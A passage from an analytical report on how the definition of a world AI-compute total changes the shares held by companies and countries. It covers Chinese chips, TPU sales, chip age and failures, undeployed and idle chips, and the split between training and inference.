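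The estimates also disagree about the mix of models. Epoch's figure for 2025 is 200,000 of the older 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, which is more than twice as powerful. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. At Epoch's conversion rates, Bernstein's estimate would be about 0.39 million H100e instead of 0.53 million, and China's share of the reference count would fall from 5.7 to 5.0 percent. Leaving out Chinese-designed chips would reduce the share to about 2 percent, since Chinese companies bought only about 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia's chips through official channels.

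### When Google's chips go on sale

The distinction between custom and merchant chips started to become less clear in 2026, when outside buyers began buying TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of v7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Google and Broadcom also plan to sell TPUs to other cloud companies.

A rule that counts only chips sold to outside buyers now gives odd results. Some analysts forecast that more than 4 million TPUs will ship in 2026, of which about 600,000 would go to Anthropic. The rule would count those 600,000 and exclude most of the rest, even though the chips in Anthropic's data centers could be identical to the ones in Google's.

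The sales also make TPU volumes harder to infer. Google pays about $12,000 for a v7, but dividing Anthropic's $21 billion by 600,000 chips gives $35,000 each, probably because the orders include complete systems or deliveries after 2026. Dividing the $21 billion by Google's price would give 1.75 million chips, almost three times as many. Analysts at the bank HSBC expect Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78 percent in 2026, so using the 90 percent estimated for 2025 would overstate Google's spending that year by about 15 percent.

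### In-house chips in competition law

Competition authorities also have to decide whether to count chips that companies make for themselves, because a firm's market share depends on which products are in the market. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), its decision on Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, considered TPUs by name. Nvidia argued for a market covering every kind of data-center processor, including chips that companies such as Google had developed in-house. A broader market would have made Nvidia's share smaller. Nvidia also argued that cloud companies' own chips limited what it could charge them.

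The Commission rejected the broad market and defined a separate one for "discrete" data-center GPUs, meaning GPUs that are not built into another processor. All the end customers who answered its questions about substitutes had chosen Nvidia for the GPU-equipped data centers they bought between 2017 and 2019, and had considered at most AMD as an alternative. Custom chips typically served one customer and a narrow set of tasks. Most end customers said that they would not rent a cloud company's in-house chips, such as TPUs, even if GPUs became more expensive. Some of them, especially European universities and research centers, did not want to move their data to cloud companies outside Europe.

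The Commission looked at the same market again when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software distributes work among GPUs. According to EU Reporter, it found in December 2024 that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in data-center GPUs worldwide. It considered in-house production as an alternative for customers, but only for software like Run:ai's. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, as MLex's *Details of Nvidia-Run:ai deal clearance published by EU Commission* (2025) reports. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, had opposed it. Its *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* listed Google, Amazon and Meta among the competing chip suppliers that Nvidia might shut out, which suggests a broader view of Nvidia's rivals.

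The Commission's reasoning suits its purpose of finding out whether buyers can switch away from a seller that raises prices. A TPU that Google will not sell doesn't help a university that needs its own hardware. A total that counts only merchant chips is therefore useful for judging how much a new AI company depends on Nvidia. Even for that purpose, the 2019 evidence is becoming outdated, since Anthropic now both rents and buys TPUs.

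The reasoning does not apply to a measure of who could overpower everyone else. That depends on what an actor can compute, and a TPU does the same work for Google whether or not anyone else could have bought it. Amazon's Trainium chips also belong in the total when measuring another actor's share, because Amazon could use them to resist that actor. Google uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs as substitutes. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who claims that Google has to install many Nvidia GPUs because it does not have enough TPUs to fill its data centers.

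The two measures give very different results for Nvidia. It has 80 to 90 percent or more of the market as the Commission defines it, but Epoch AI believes that the company owns very little of the hardware it makes and rents at least some of the computing power for its own research. Nvidia can decide who gets its next chips, but not what other companies compute on the chips they already own.

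## Older and retired chips

Chips stay in service for years, so a world total also depends on how long it counts them. A count can include every chip ever sold, drop chips past a fixed age, or subtract an estimate of the chips that have failed or been switched off. For the end of 2025, these methods give similar shares because about two-thirds of the compute in the reference count was less than a year old. The shares will differ more if growth in compute slows.

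The reference count does not subtract retired chips, but it leaves out chips from before its records begin, which sets a rough age limit. At the end of 2025, the records went back four years for Nvidia, about three for Google and two for the other makers. Epoch AI starts its Nvidia data in 2022 partly because it thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. In early 2025, Epoch estimated the installed compute of Nvidia's chips alone and did subtract expected failures.

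### The age formula

Suppose the total compute sold to date, S, multiplies by g each year. Then n years ago it was S/gⁿ. Every chip in that earlier total is now more than n years old, and every chip sold since is younger. The fraction of today's total that is older than n years is therefore

(S / gⁿ) / S = g⁻ⁿ

| Yearly growth of the total | Older than 2 years | Older than 3 years | Older than 6 years |
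|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5-fold | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Epoch AI estimated the 3.3-fold rate by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The share of the total more than three years old would be 5 percent at the low end of that interval and 1.5 percent at the high end. The 2.5-fold rate describes sales since 2024, which Epoch AI contrasts with growth of roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Both rates are for sales per quarter, but the total grows at the same rate if sales grow steadily for several years.

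Rapid growth in total compute reduces an older chip generation's share even while its owners keep using it. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, provided 87 percent of the installed compute from Nvidia chips at the end of 2022. Two years later its share was 21 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, although the Ampere chips in service provided slightly more compute than before.

The January 2026 edition of Epoch's quarterly sales estimates also directly gives the ages of the chips in the reference count. The last row shows what remains of the 20 million.

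| Year of sale | Million H100e | Share of the reference count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | about 13.1 | 66% |

About 8 percent of the count was more than two years old at the end of 2025, close to the formula's 9 percent. Only 1.4 percent was more than three years old, half of what the formula gives, probably because the count is missing early sales. Epoch's separate estimate for Nvidia implies that about 0.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips were already in service at the end of 2021. Adding them would raise the fraction older than three years to 2.9 percent.

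Early TPUs are also missing from the count. If Google had another 0.3 million H100e of these chips, counting both them and the early Nvidia chips would raise Google's share from 25 to at least 25.7 percent.

### Age limits and shares at the end of 2025

An age limit changes an actor's share only if its chips are older or younger than the world's. If o is the fraction of the actor's compute that is past the limit and O is the same fraction for the world, the removing rule becomes

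s' = s × (1 − o) / (1 − O)

The next table applies this to Google and China, assuming that Google's Nvidia chips have the same mix of ages as all Nvidia chips sold.

| Chips counted | World, million H100e | Google | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since records began | 20 | 25% | 5.7% |
| Sold in the last three years | 19.7 | 25% | 5.8% |
| Sold in the last two years | 18.4 | 25% | 5.4% |
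| Sold in the last year | 13.1 | 28% | 4.9% |

A three-year age limit makes almost no difference. A two-year limit removes the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the United States banned those sales in October 2023. Only a one-year limit changes Google's share noticeably, but it is an implausible choice because it excludes most of the world's H100s and gives the most weight to new chips, some of which buyers had not yet installed.

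The hyperscalers' majority is just as stable. They held 63 percent of the total in the first quarter of 2024, when cumulative sales were about 2.5 million H100e. Dropping everything sold up to then gives

(14.2 − 0.63 × 2.5) / (20 − 2.5) ≈ 0.72

compared with 71 percent for the full count.

OpenAI's compute is probably newer than average. Epoch AI estimates that the company used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each increase came from newly bought chips, 77 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and counting only chips that new would raise its share of the world total from 8.5 to 10 percent. The real effect may be smaller, because cloud companies can rent older chips to OpenAI.

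In an age limit, the definition of age matters more than the number of years. Nvidia began shipping H100s in 2022 but was still selling H100s and H200s in late 2025, and the two added about 0.7 million H100e that year. If a chip's age is counted from the first shipment of its design, a three-year limit at the end of 2025 removes every H100, including those a few months old. With A100s, China versions and early TPUs, the total removed is about 4.8 million H100e, or 24 percent of the count. This total includes H200s because Epoch does not separate them from H100s. Without these chips, Google's share would be about 30 percent. A limit meant to exclude worn-out hardware should therefore count age from the date of sale.

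### Failures

Epoch's early-2025 estimate for Nvidia removes chips gradually, assuming that their lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that curve, about 2 percent of chips have failed after two years, 9 percent after three, 25 percent after four, and 50 percent after five.

The five-year mean is a compromise between two studies that Epoch AI cites. Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan processors for six years and found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per chip. The other figure comes from the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, in which 16,384 H100s had 268 failures in 54 days:

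16,384 × 54 / 268 ≈ 3,300 days

or about nine years per chip. Some of the failures in both studies may have been repairable, so Epoch treats the two figures as lower bounds on how long chips last.

Epoch's total for Nvidia rounds to 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 4 million H100e, if the mean chip life is five or nine years. It rounds to 3 × 10²¹ if the mean is three years. The pessimistic three-year assumption therefore removes about a quarter of the compute, though the size of the gap is very uncertain because both totals are rounded to one digit.

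The same curves remove less from the reference count because most of the chips in it are new. If we assume each year's sales all took place at midyear, the five-year curve removes about 0.2 million H100e (1 percent) and the three-year curve removes 2.1 million (11 percent). The three-year figure is somewhat too high because that bell curve is wide enough to put 2 percent of failures before the chip is sold.

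Neither correction changes shares much, because every owner has some chips fail. Even if 11 percent of the world's compute had failed and none of it was Google's, Google's share would be 28 percent.

### Why owners retire chips that still work

Owners also replace chips that still work, partly because of electricity. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the B200 at 1,200 watts, but an A100 provides only 0.32 H100e and a B200 provides 2.5, so the A100 needs about 2.7 times as much power for the same number of operations. An owner whose site has no spare power can get much more compute by replacing A100s with B200s. An owner with spare power and too few chips is better off keeping both.

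Chips lose value as buyers come to prefer newer ones, but an older chip can still do as much arithmetic as it did when new. Epoch assumes that prices fall 30 percent each year, which fits the anecdotal evidence it cites that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release.

Demand in 2026 seems to have been strong enough to keep older chips running. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year. Anthropic's deal for xAI's Colossus 1 is further evidence. According to Epoch AI, that data center had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025, so its first chips were at least 20 months old when Anthropic agreed to the deal. This is weak evidence about chips that are four or five years old, and Epoch AI says exact service lives are controversial. It still thinks that many chips sold in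 2023 or earlier are probably in use.

Owners may also sell retired chips, which can change shares more than scrapping them would. If the hyperscalers had sold all 1.6 million H100e they held in early 2024, their share at the end of 2025 would have been 63 percent rather than 71 percent. There is no sign of sales on that scale. Epoch reasons that if owners typically keep a chip for three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total (1/2.3³).

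Resales can also cause double counting in lists of clusters. A researcher may record a chip at its first site, miss the site's closure, and record the chip again at its second site. A count of chipmakers' sales avoids this because it includes each chip only once.

### After a slowdown

The formula depends only on growth during the last n years, so a slowdown takes three years to have its full effect on a three-year limit. If the total had started growing 1.5-fold a year at the beginning of 2026, it would reach 67.5 million H100e at the end of 2028, and the reference count of 20 million would be 30 percent of it. If sales were flat instead, at 13 million H100e a year from 2026 on, the total would reach 85 million at the end of 2030, and 46 million of that, or 54 percent, would be more than three years old.

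Actual growth in 2026 was much faster than either case. Epoch sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips.

Suppose growth does slow, and the world has 100 million H100e, of which 30 million are more than three years old. Actors A and B each own 45 million, and other owners have the remaining 10 million. A bought most of its chips recently, so only 4.5 million of its H100e are past the three-year limit, compared with 25 million of B's and 0.5 million of the other owners'. The last column assumes that a quarter of the old chips have failed, which is the share Epoch's five-year curve gives for four-year-old chips, and ignores the few failures among newer ones.

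| Owner | Everything sold | Three-year limit | Failures subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| B | 45% | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| Others | 10% | 13.6% | 10.7% |

A has a majority only under the three-year limit, which counts twice as much compute for A as for B. After a slowdown this large, an actor with no chips more than three years old would need only 35 percent of all compute sold to cross the threshold under that limit (0.5 × 0.7). At the end of 2025, it would have needed 49.3 percent.

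Subtracting failed chips is better than applying an age limit when measuring who could overpower everyone else, because B could still use its old working chips against A. Counting in H100e already accounts for their lower speed, so an age limit would penalize them twice. Old chips also have less memory and use more power per H100e, which the count misses, but that justifies giving them a lower weight, not excluding them. If B didn't have enough electricity to run all its chips, it would switch off the oldest first, and the count should then leave out those it couldn't power.

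## Undeployed and idle chips

New chips can lack electricity too. In October 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was keeping new Nvidia servers in warehouses because some of its data centers lacked the power to run them. Journalists call such hardware "dark GPUs". *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) applies the term to any purchased GPU that its owner cannot switch on or use fully, so it covers both servers in a warehouse and servers that are running but half busy.

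At the end of 2025, probably 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100e in the reference count were not yet running. Leaving those chips out changes an actor's share only if the fraction of its chips not yet running differs from everyone else's.

| Condition of the chip | In the reference count | What it needs before it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Finished but unsold | no | a buyer, sometimes an export license |
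| Sold but not installed | yes | assembly, delivery, a place in a data center |
| Installed without power or customers | yes | electricity or work |
| Operational with low utilization | yes | work |

### Chips the maker still holds

Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished products in stock in late January 2026, valued at production cost. Reuters reported that the stock at the end of 2025 included about 700,000 H200s, which Epoch AI thinks Nvidia meant to sell to Chinese customers once the United States allowed it. At 1 H100e each, these chips equal 3.5 percent of the reference count.

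At $3,480 each, the H200s account for about $2.4 billion of the stock. Epoch attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips. If the remaining AI chips cost as much per H100e as an H200, they add another 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e. Most of them are Blackwells, which Epoch assumes reach buyers within about a quarter. They will therefore appear as sales in early 2026, so leaving them out of a count for the end of 2025 only delays their inclusion by about a quarter.

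Export controls can hold chips back for longer. After the American restrictions of April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, or 600,000 to 700,000 chips. At 0.15 H100e each, these equal only about 100,000 H100e. Stranded chips can also return to the market. AMD wrote off $800 million of its MI308X, which was also restricted, then reversed $360 million of that when it received licenses and sold some of the stock.

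Adding the H200s and H20s to the total would increase it by 0.8 million H100e, or 4 percent. Google's share would fall from 25 to 24 percent and the hyperscalers' from 71 to 68 percent. The buyer matters more than the addition itself. If Chinese companies bought all 700,000 H200s, their share would rise from 5.7 to 8.9 percent:

(1.14 + 0.7) / (20 + 0.7) ≈ 0.089

A count of how much compute each actor can use should leave out Nvidia's unsold chips until someone buys them. Nvidia could in principle install and use them, and the stranded chips and the Blackwells together would give it about 2.2 million H100e, nearly as much as Meta has. But Nvidia makes its money by selling these chips, and it would need data centers to run them.

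### From sale to operation

Epoch AI counts most chips when the chipmaker records the revenue. The buyer at that point may be a company that assembles servers, which builds the chips into racks and ships them to a cloud company. The cloud company then connects the racks to power, cooling and a network, and tests them. The deployment lag is the time these steps take.

The formula for old chips also works for chips too new to be running. If the total sold multiplies by g each year and every chip waits L years, the chips in operation are those sold more than L years ago:

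running = sold × g⁻ᴸ

The total compute sold to date tripled in 2025. At that rate, 76 percent of it would be running if chips took one quarter to deploy after sale, and 58 percent if they took two. Epoch AI uses the totals in its sales data instead and gets about 16 million H100e (80 percent) for a one-quarter lag and 12 million (60 percent) for two. The lag matters this much only because the total is growing so fast. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the shares would be 90 and 82 percent.

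Evidence for the length of the lag is thin. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months from delivery to the first revenue, and by late 2025 it had shortened this to "weeks". These figures come from one company and leave out the time that chips spend with a server assembler. New designs can also cause delays across the industry. In early 2025 many of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which contain Blackwell chips, overheated, and cloud companies that had already received them reportedly could not use them for months. Epoch AI knows of no comparable trouble with the next version, the GB300. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

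Using a single lag for all chips can also mislead. Epoch gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work almost at once. Under that assumption, 11 million H100e of the reference count would be running, made up of the 6.7 million sold by the end of 2024 and a third of the 13.3 million sold in 2025. If every chip waited a year, only the 6.7 million would be running. When sales grow quickly, the chips that owners install promptly make up a large part of the running total.

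It isn't clear whether Epoch's figures for Trainium2 and Huawei count chips sold or chips deployed, so those figures may need no adjustment. Trainium2 chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 come to about 0.2 million H100e, so treating them as already running would barely change the 16 million.

### OpenAI's share at each lag

Epoch AI's latest estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on data-center power, so it covers only chips in operation.

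| Lag | World total, million H100e | OpenAI's share | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all chips sold) | 20 | 9% | 6–11% |
| One quarter | 16 | 11% | 8–14% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 15% | 10–18% |

The 9 percent figure divides OpenAI's running chips by all chips sold, so it understates OpenAI's share by a fifth if the lag is one quarter and by two-fifths if it is two. For a larger developer, the same error could make a majority share look like a minority. A company using 6.5 million of 12 million running H100e would have a 54 percent share, but only 32.5 percent if measured against the 20 million sold.

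The 15 percent is probably too high for a different reason. Epoch converts OpenAI's power into H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia had sold by the time of installation. With a longer lag, fewer of OpenAI's chips were Blackwells, which do more work per watt, so the same 1.9 gigawatts contains less compute. Epoch says uncertainty about the lag can multiply its figure for compute per watt by 0.83 to 1.16. If the low end corresponds to a lag of two quarters, OpenAI had about 1.44 million H100e, or 12 percent of the running total. If the high end corresponds to half a quarter, it had about 2 million of 18 million, or 11 percent. OpenAI's share therefore depends much less on the lag than the table suggests, as long as its compute and the total are calculated with the same lag.

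### Equal and unequal lags

An equal lag cancels out of an owner's share when its fleet and the world's grow at the same rate, as with Google's 25 percent (5 of 20 million sold, or 4 of 16 million running). If the actor's fleet multiplies by gₐ each year and the world's by g, its share of running chips is

s' = s × (g / gₐ)ᴸ

A buyer whose fleet grows faster than the world's can hold a majority of all chips sold well before it holds a majority of the chips in operation. Suppose an actor holds 52 percent of all chips sold, and its fleet quadruples each year while the world's triples. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the actor has 48.4 percent of the running chips. If the lag is two quarters, it has 45 percent.

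This seems to lower Google's share slightly. Epoch estimates in its newer model that 69 percent of Google's chips (3.4 million H100e) and 74 percent of Meta's (1.7 million) were operational at the end of 2025. With 16 million H100e running worldwide, Google's share would be 21 percent and Meta's 11 percent. More of Google's fleet was new, since about a quarter of its TPU compute arrived in the last three months of the year, compared with 22 percent worldwide. But Epoch's interval for the operational portion of Google's chips is 55 to 88 percent, so Google's share of operational compute could still match the simpler answer of 25 percent.

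Companies can also install chips at different speeds. If an owner of 5 million H100e needed two quarters for installation and everyone else needed one, it would have 3 million of the 15 million H100e in operation, or 20 percent. In 2026 there was some reason to suspect that Amazon had such a delay.

### Waiting for power

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company's biggest problem was a shortage of power, not a surplus of chips. He warned that without enough power, Microsoft could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in", according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. The company was short of buildings with power and water already connected. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) described a California facility that had waited six years for electricity. Such buildings are weak evidence of idle chips,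 since companies have little reason to install chips in a data center that has no power.

The Amazon emails give more direct evidence. Business Insider found that Amazon's cloud division expected $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion more each month, under a program that lets it take ownership before the destination is ready. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that some sites had floor space for more racks but no power for them, and that at least one team had no clear path for moving incoming racks into data centers. Amazon denied lacking a deployment plan. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that the company calls keeping finished hardware near its destination "best business practice". The emails do not show that all the racks were idle.

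These deliveries are less than 1 percent of the roughly 32 million H100e sold worldwide by mid-2026. The racks use B300 chips, which cost $17,000 per H100e in 2025, so $5 billion buys at most 0.3 million H100e. A full rack of 72 chips can draw 142 kilowatts, so running all the racks would take up to 230 megawatts. But if racks arrived at the planned rate and Amazon stored each one for six months, it would have more than a million H100e in storage.

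Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that $200 to $300 billion of chips across the industry were in storage or without power. That is two to three quarters' worth of sales at Nvidia's latest data-center revenue of $107.6 billion a quarter. It would put the lag at or above the top of Epoch's range, which is possible but would need better evidence than one commentator's estimate.

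Construction forecasts suggest longer waits. Morgan Stanley expects American data-center developers to face a 32-gigawatt power shortfall through 2028, more than the roughly 21 gigawatts that all the chips in the reference count and their computing equipment would draw. The research firm Sightline Climate estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the AI data centers due in the United States in 2026 will be late or canceled (Sims 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year were under construction.

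A canceled building leaves chips idle only if someone has already bought the chips. Epoch argues that a lasting shortage of places to put chips would eventually reduce sales, because buyers would stop paying for hardware they can't use. Sales were still growing quickly in 2026, which suggests that no severe backlog had built up earlier. But Epoch acknowledges that buyers may stock up for a while to secure scarce supply, as Amazon's program does. Even chipmakers may not know how much capacity is idle, according to a Wall Street Journal column cited in The Week's *Data centers*.

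Chips that do have power seem easy to rent out. In its *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), CoreWeave said it was "largely sold out" for the near term and that average prices had risen for its A100s, H100s, H200s and L40s. Most of these are older chips, which customers would probably drop first in a glut.

Demand in China may be different, and sales data can't show which data centers there lack customers. But excluding idle chips in China could have little effect on anyone else's share. If half of the Chinese-owned compute in the reference count were idle, excluding it would cut China's share from 5.7 to 2.9 percent but raise Google's only from 25 to 25.7 percent.

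### How busy running chips are

A chip can be powered and rented but still idle. Epoch's estimates of the compute that developers use don't adjust for this, so the figure of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI covers all the chips available to the company, including any that are idle at times.

Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing, examined tens of thousands of customers' clusters on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds and found that GPUs were busy 5 percent of the time on average. TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused* reports that one customer reached 49 percent on its H200s and 30 percent on its H100s. Cast AI benefits from showing that companies waste money, and its sample consists of companies that rent cloud servers, not the laboratories that train frontier models.

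A VentureBeat survey supports this. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. The 385 people who answered between July and September 2026 came from organizations with at least 100 employees, and some were consultants answering for their main client. Part of the idle time may be deliberate, since companies keep spare chips for periods of heavy demand.

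CoreWeave's full order book is consistent with these results. A cloud company is sold out when customers have reserved all its chips, and customers pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. Fear of shortages makes them reserve more than they need, which makes the shortage worse.

Rod Evans, a vice president at Nvidia, said that at most 70 percent of the electricity a large AI data center draws goes into AI work, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. Cooling and power conversion take 20 percent, and badly configured racks, failures and restarts take another 10. Only that last 10 percent, an eighth of the 80 percent that reaches the computing equipment, concerns the chips. This is far less waste than Cast AI found, but Nvidia's figure covers faults and not a lack of work.

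Weighting shares by utilization would favor whoever keeps its chips busiest. If an actor's chips are busy a fraction uₐ of the time and the world's a fraction u, its share becomes

s' = s × uₐ / u

Suppose OpenAI, with 11 percent of the running total, kept its chips busy 60 percent of the time and everyone else kept theirs busy 30 percent of the time. OpenAI's share of the work done would be about 20 percent. If everyone else's chips were busy only 5 percent of the time, the Cast AI figure, OpenAI's share would be about 59 percent. That majority would come entirely from applying a figure for ordinary cloud customers to Google, Meta and the rest of the world.

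A majority that depends on excluding idle chips would also be easy to undo. Owners can put powered chips to work within minutes, and rivals facing a threat would have strong reason to do so. Low utilization is therefore a poor reason to remove chips from the world total.

### Whether waiting chips should count

It is harder to decide whether to count chips that have no electricity supply. Their owner can deploy them later, and nobody else can use them in the meantime. If a majority threshold counted only running chips, a company could weaken its rivals by buying most of the world's new supply, and stay under the limit by leaving the chips in warehouses.

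An owner can also use stored chips without waiting for more electricity by replacing older chips with them. By Epoch's power figures, replacing H100s with B200s increases compute by about 76 percent on the same power. But the owner may have to rebuild the hall first to fit the new chips, because GB300 racks need liquid cooling and much more power per rack than older servers.

However, chips can't train or run a model without power, staff and network connections, and the wait for these can be long. An Amazon executive reportedly told his team that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in west Texas that the company would have to build housing for construction workers for the two or three years the projects take. Money alone can't shorten such a delay to a few weeks, so the stockpile is useless in a sudden crisis.

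Stored chips also become a smaller share of the world total over time. A million H100e in a warehouse in mid-2026 was about 3 percent of the total. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 200 million H100e in two years, and the same chips would be half a percent of it.

A count can give waiting chips a weight v between 0 and 1, as with gaming cards. Take an actor with 7.5 million H100e running and 3 million waiting, in a world with 16 million running and 4 million waiting. It has 47 percent of the running chips and 52.5 percent of all chips sold. Its weighted share is

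s' = (7.5 + 3v) / (16 + 4v)

which reaches one half when v is 0.5. Whether this actor has a majority thus depends on whether a waiting chip is worth more than half a running one. For a danger that could unfold within weeks, the weight should be close to zero for most of them. For one that builds over several years, it should be close to one, except for chips whose power will arrive only after they are obsolete. The location matters as well: a rack that needs three more weeks of testing is almost as good as a running one, while a rack meant for a site with no grid connection may be worth very little.

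## Training, inference and other uses of the same chips

Among chips that have power and customers, some train models, some run finished ones, and some choose the advertisements people see on Instagram. People who worry about a race to build the most capable model may want to count only "training capacity". That phrase can mean chips that are used for training, linked closely enough for it, or designed for it, and each meaning gives a different total.

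The meanings differ because most accelerators can do both training and inference. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and describes its compute in its IPO filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

### How developers divide their compute

Developing a new model takes far more compute than the training run that produces it. OpenAI spent a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about $5 billion of this to research and development. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material generated by models). Running models for users cost $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI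 collected. Final training runs therefore accounted for about 7 percent of OpenAI's cloud compute spending, and inference for about 26 percent.

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's spending moved the other way.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
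| Serving paying customers | at most 44% | at most 27% |
| Free access to its models | at most 5% | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 52% | at least 66% |

Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so Tom's Hardware could calculate only limits. The company's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Anthropic says demand constantly exceeded its compute, so a chip shortage probably held down the share that went to customers. The shares also measure spending, so they would differ from shares of operations if one kind of work ran on cheaper chips.

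A total that counted only final training runs would be small and unstable. At the end of 2025, the four largest American developers after OpenAI together had about 4.4 million H100e. If they put 7 percent of that compute into final runs, the share of its spending that OpenAI put into them in 2024, those runs would occupy 0.31 million H100e. OpenAI could then take a majority by assigning slightly more than 0.31 million H100e, or 18 percent of its own compute, to one large run, but it would lose the majority when the run ended.

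### Cloud customers and recommendation systems

Google and Meta use many of their accelerators for work other than developing and running the most capable models (frontier AI). Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that the cloud business used about half of Google's compute in 2025. The company expected that share to be just over half in 2026. Epoch AI does not know whether Google measured the share in power, dollars or operations.

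The other half does not all belong to Google DeepMind, and DeepMind's models also use part of the cloud half, because businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud. Epoch's median estimates give DeepMind 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

A 46 percent share of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running gives DeepMind about 1.6 million. The share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent, because most of the evidence is indirect. For example, Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 under a heading that consists mainly of shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development. Epoch tentatively infers from this that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes about 40 percent of Google's compute. If the cloud business takes half,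 only 10 percent is left for search, advertising, translation and the consumer version of Gemini, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

Meta's main alternative use of the chips is recommending posts and advertisements. Its largest recommendation models are transformers, like language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 52 percent of Meta's running chips served its frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, at the end of 2025, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Epoch assigns the rest to Meta's core business, chiefly recommendations. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would support the core business, but that spending was not all on AI. Industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs.

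At the median, recommendations and other core uses accounted for 0.83 million of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e, or 5 percent of the 16 million running worldwide. Excluding them would cut Meta's share of running compute from 11 to 6 percent but raise OpenAI's only from 10.9 to 11.5 percent.

### Linked chips and minimum cluster sizes

A second way to define training capacity is by the connections between chips. A frontier model is too large for one chip. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than ten H100s can hold. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and has to process trillions of tokens, so Meta used 16,000 H100s at once. At every step, chips that share a copy of the model exchange partial results, and all the chips in the run combine their corrections to the model. A slow connection leaves the other chips waiting.

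Inference needs fast links only within each copy of the model. Users' requests are independent of one another, so an operator can put one copy in Texas and another in Finland. A company with many small clusters could serve a large number of users and still be unable to train a frontier model efficiently.

A minimum cluster size would remove smaller clusters from the total. Pilz and colleagues used a minimum that was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. They expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in clusters above this minimum, because large cloud companies usually install thousands of chips in one data center. But if smaller clusters held a tenth of the reference count and the five hyperscalers owned none of them, excluding those clusters would raise the hyperscalers' share from 71 to 79 percent.

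A much higher minimum would favor companies that concentrate their chips at a few sites. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 554,000 H100e running at its two Colossus sites, and Amazon had about 670,000 at the two sites it built for Anthropic. Each of the four sites had at least 200,000. If other companies had another 2 million H100e in sites that large, xAI would have 17 percent of a total limited to such sites, compared with 4 percent of all running compute.

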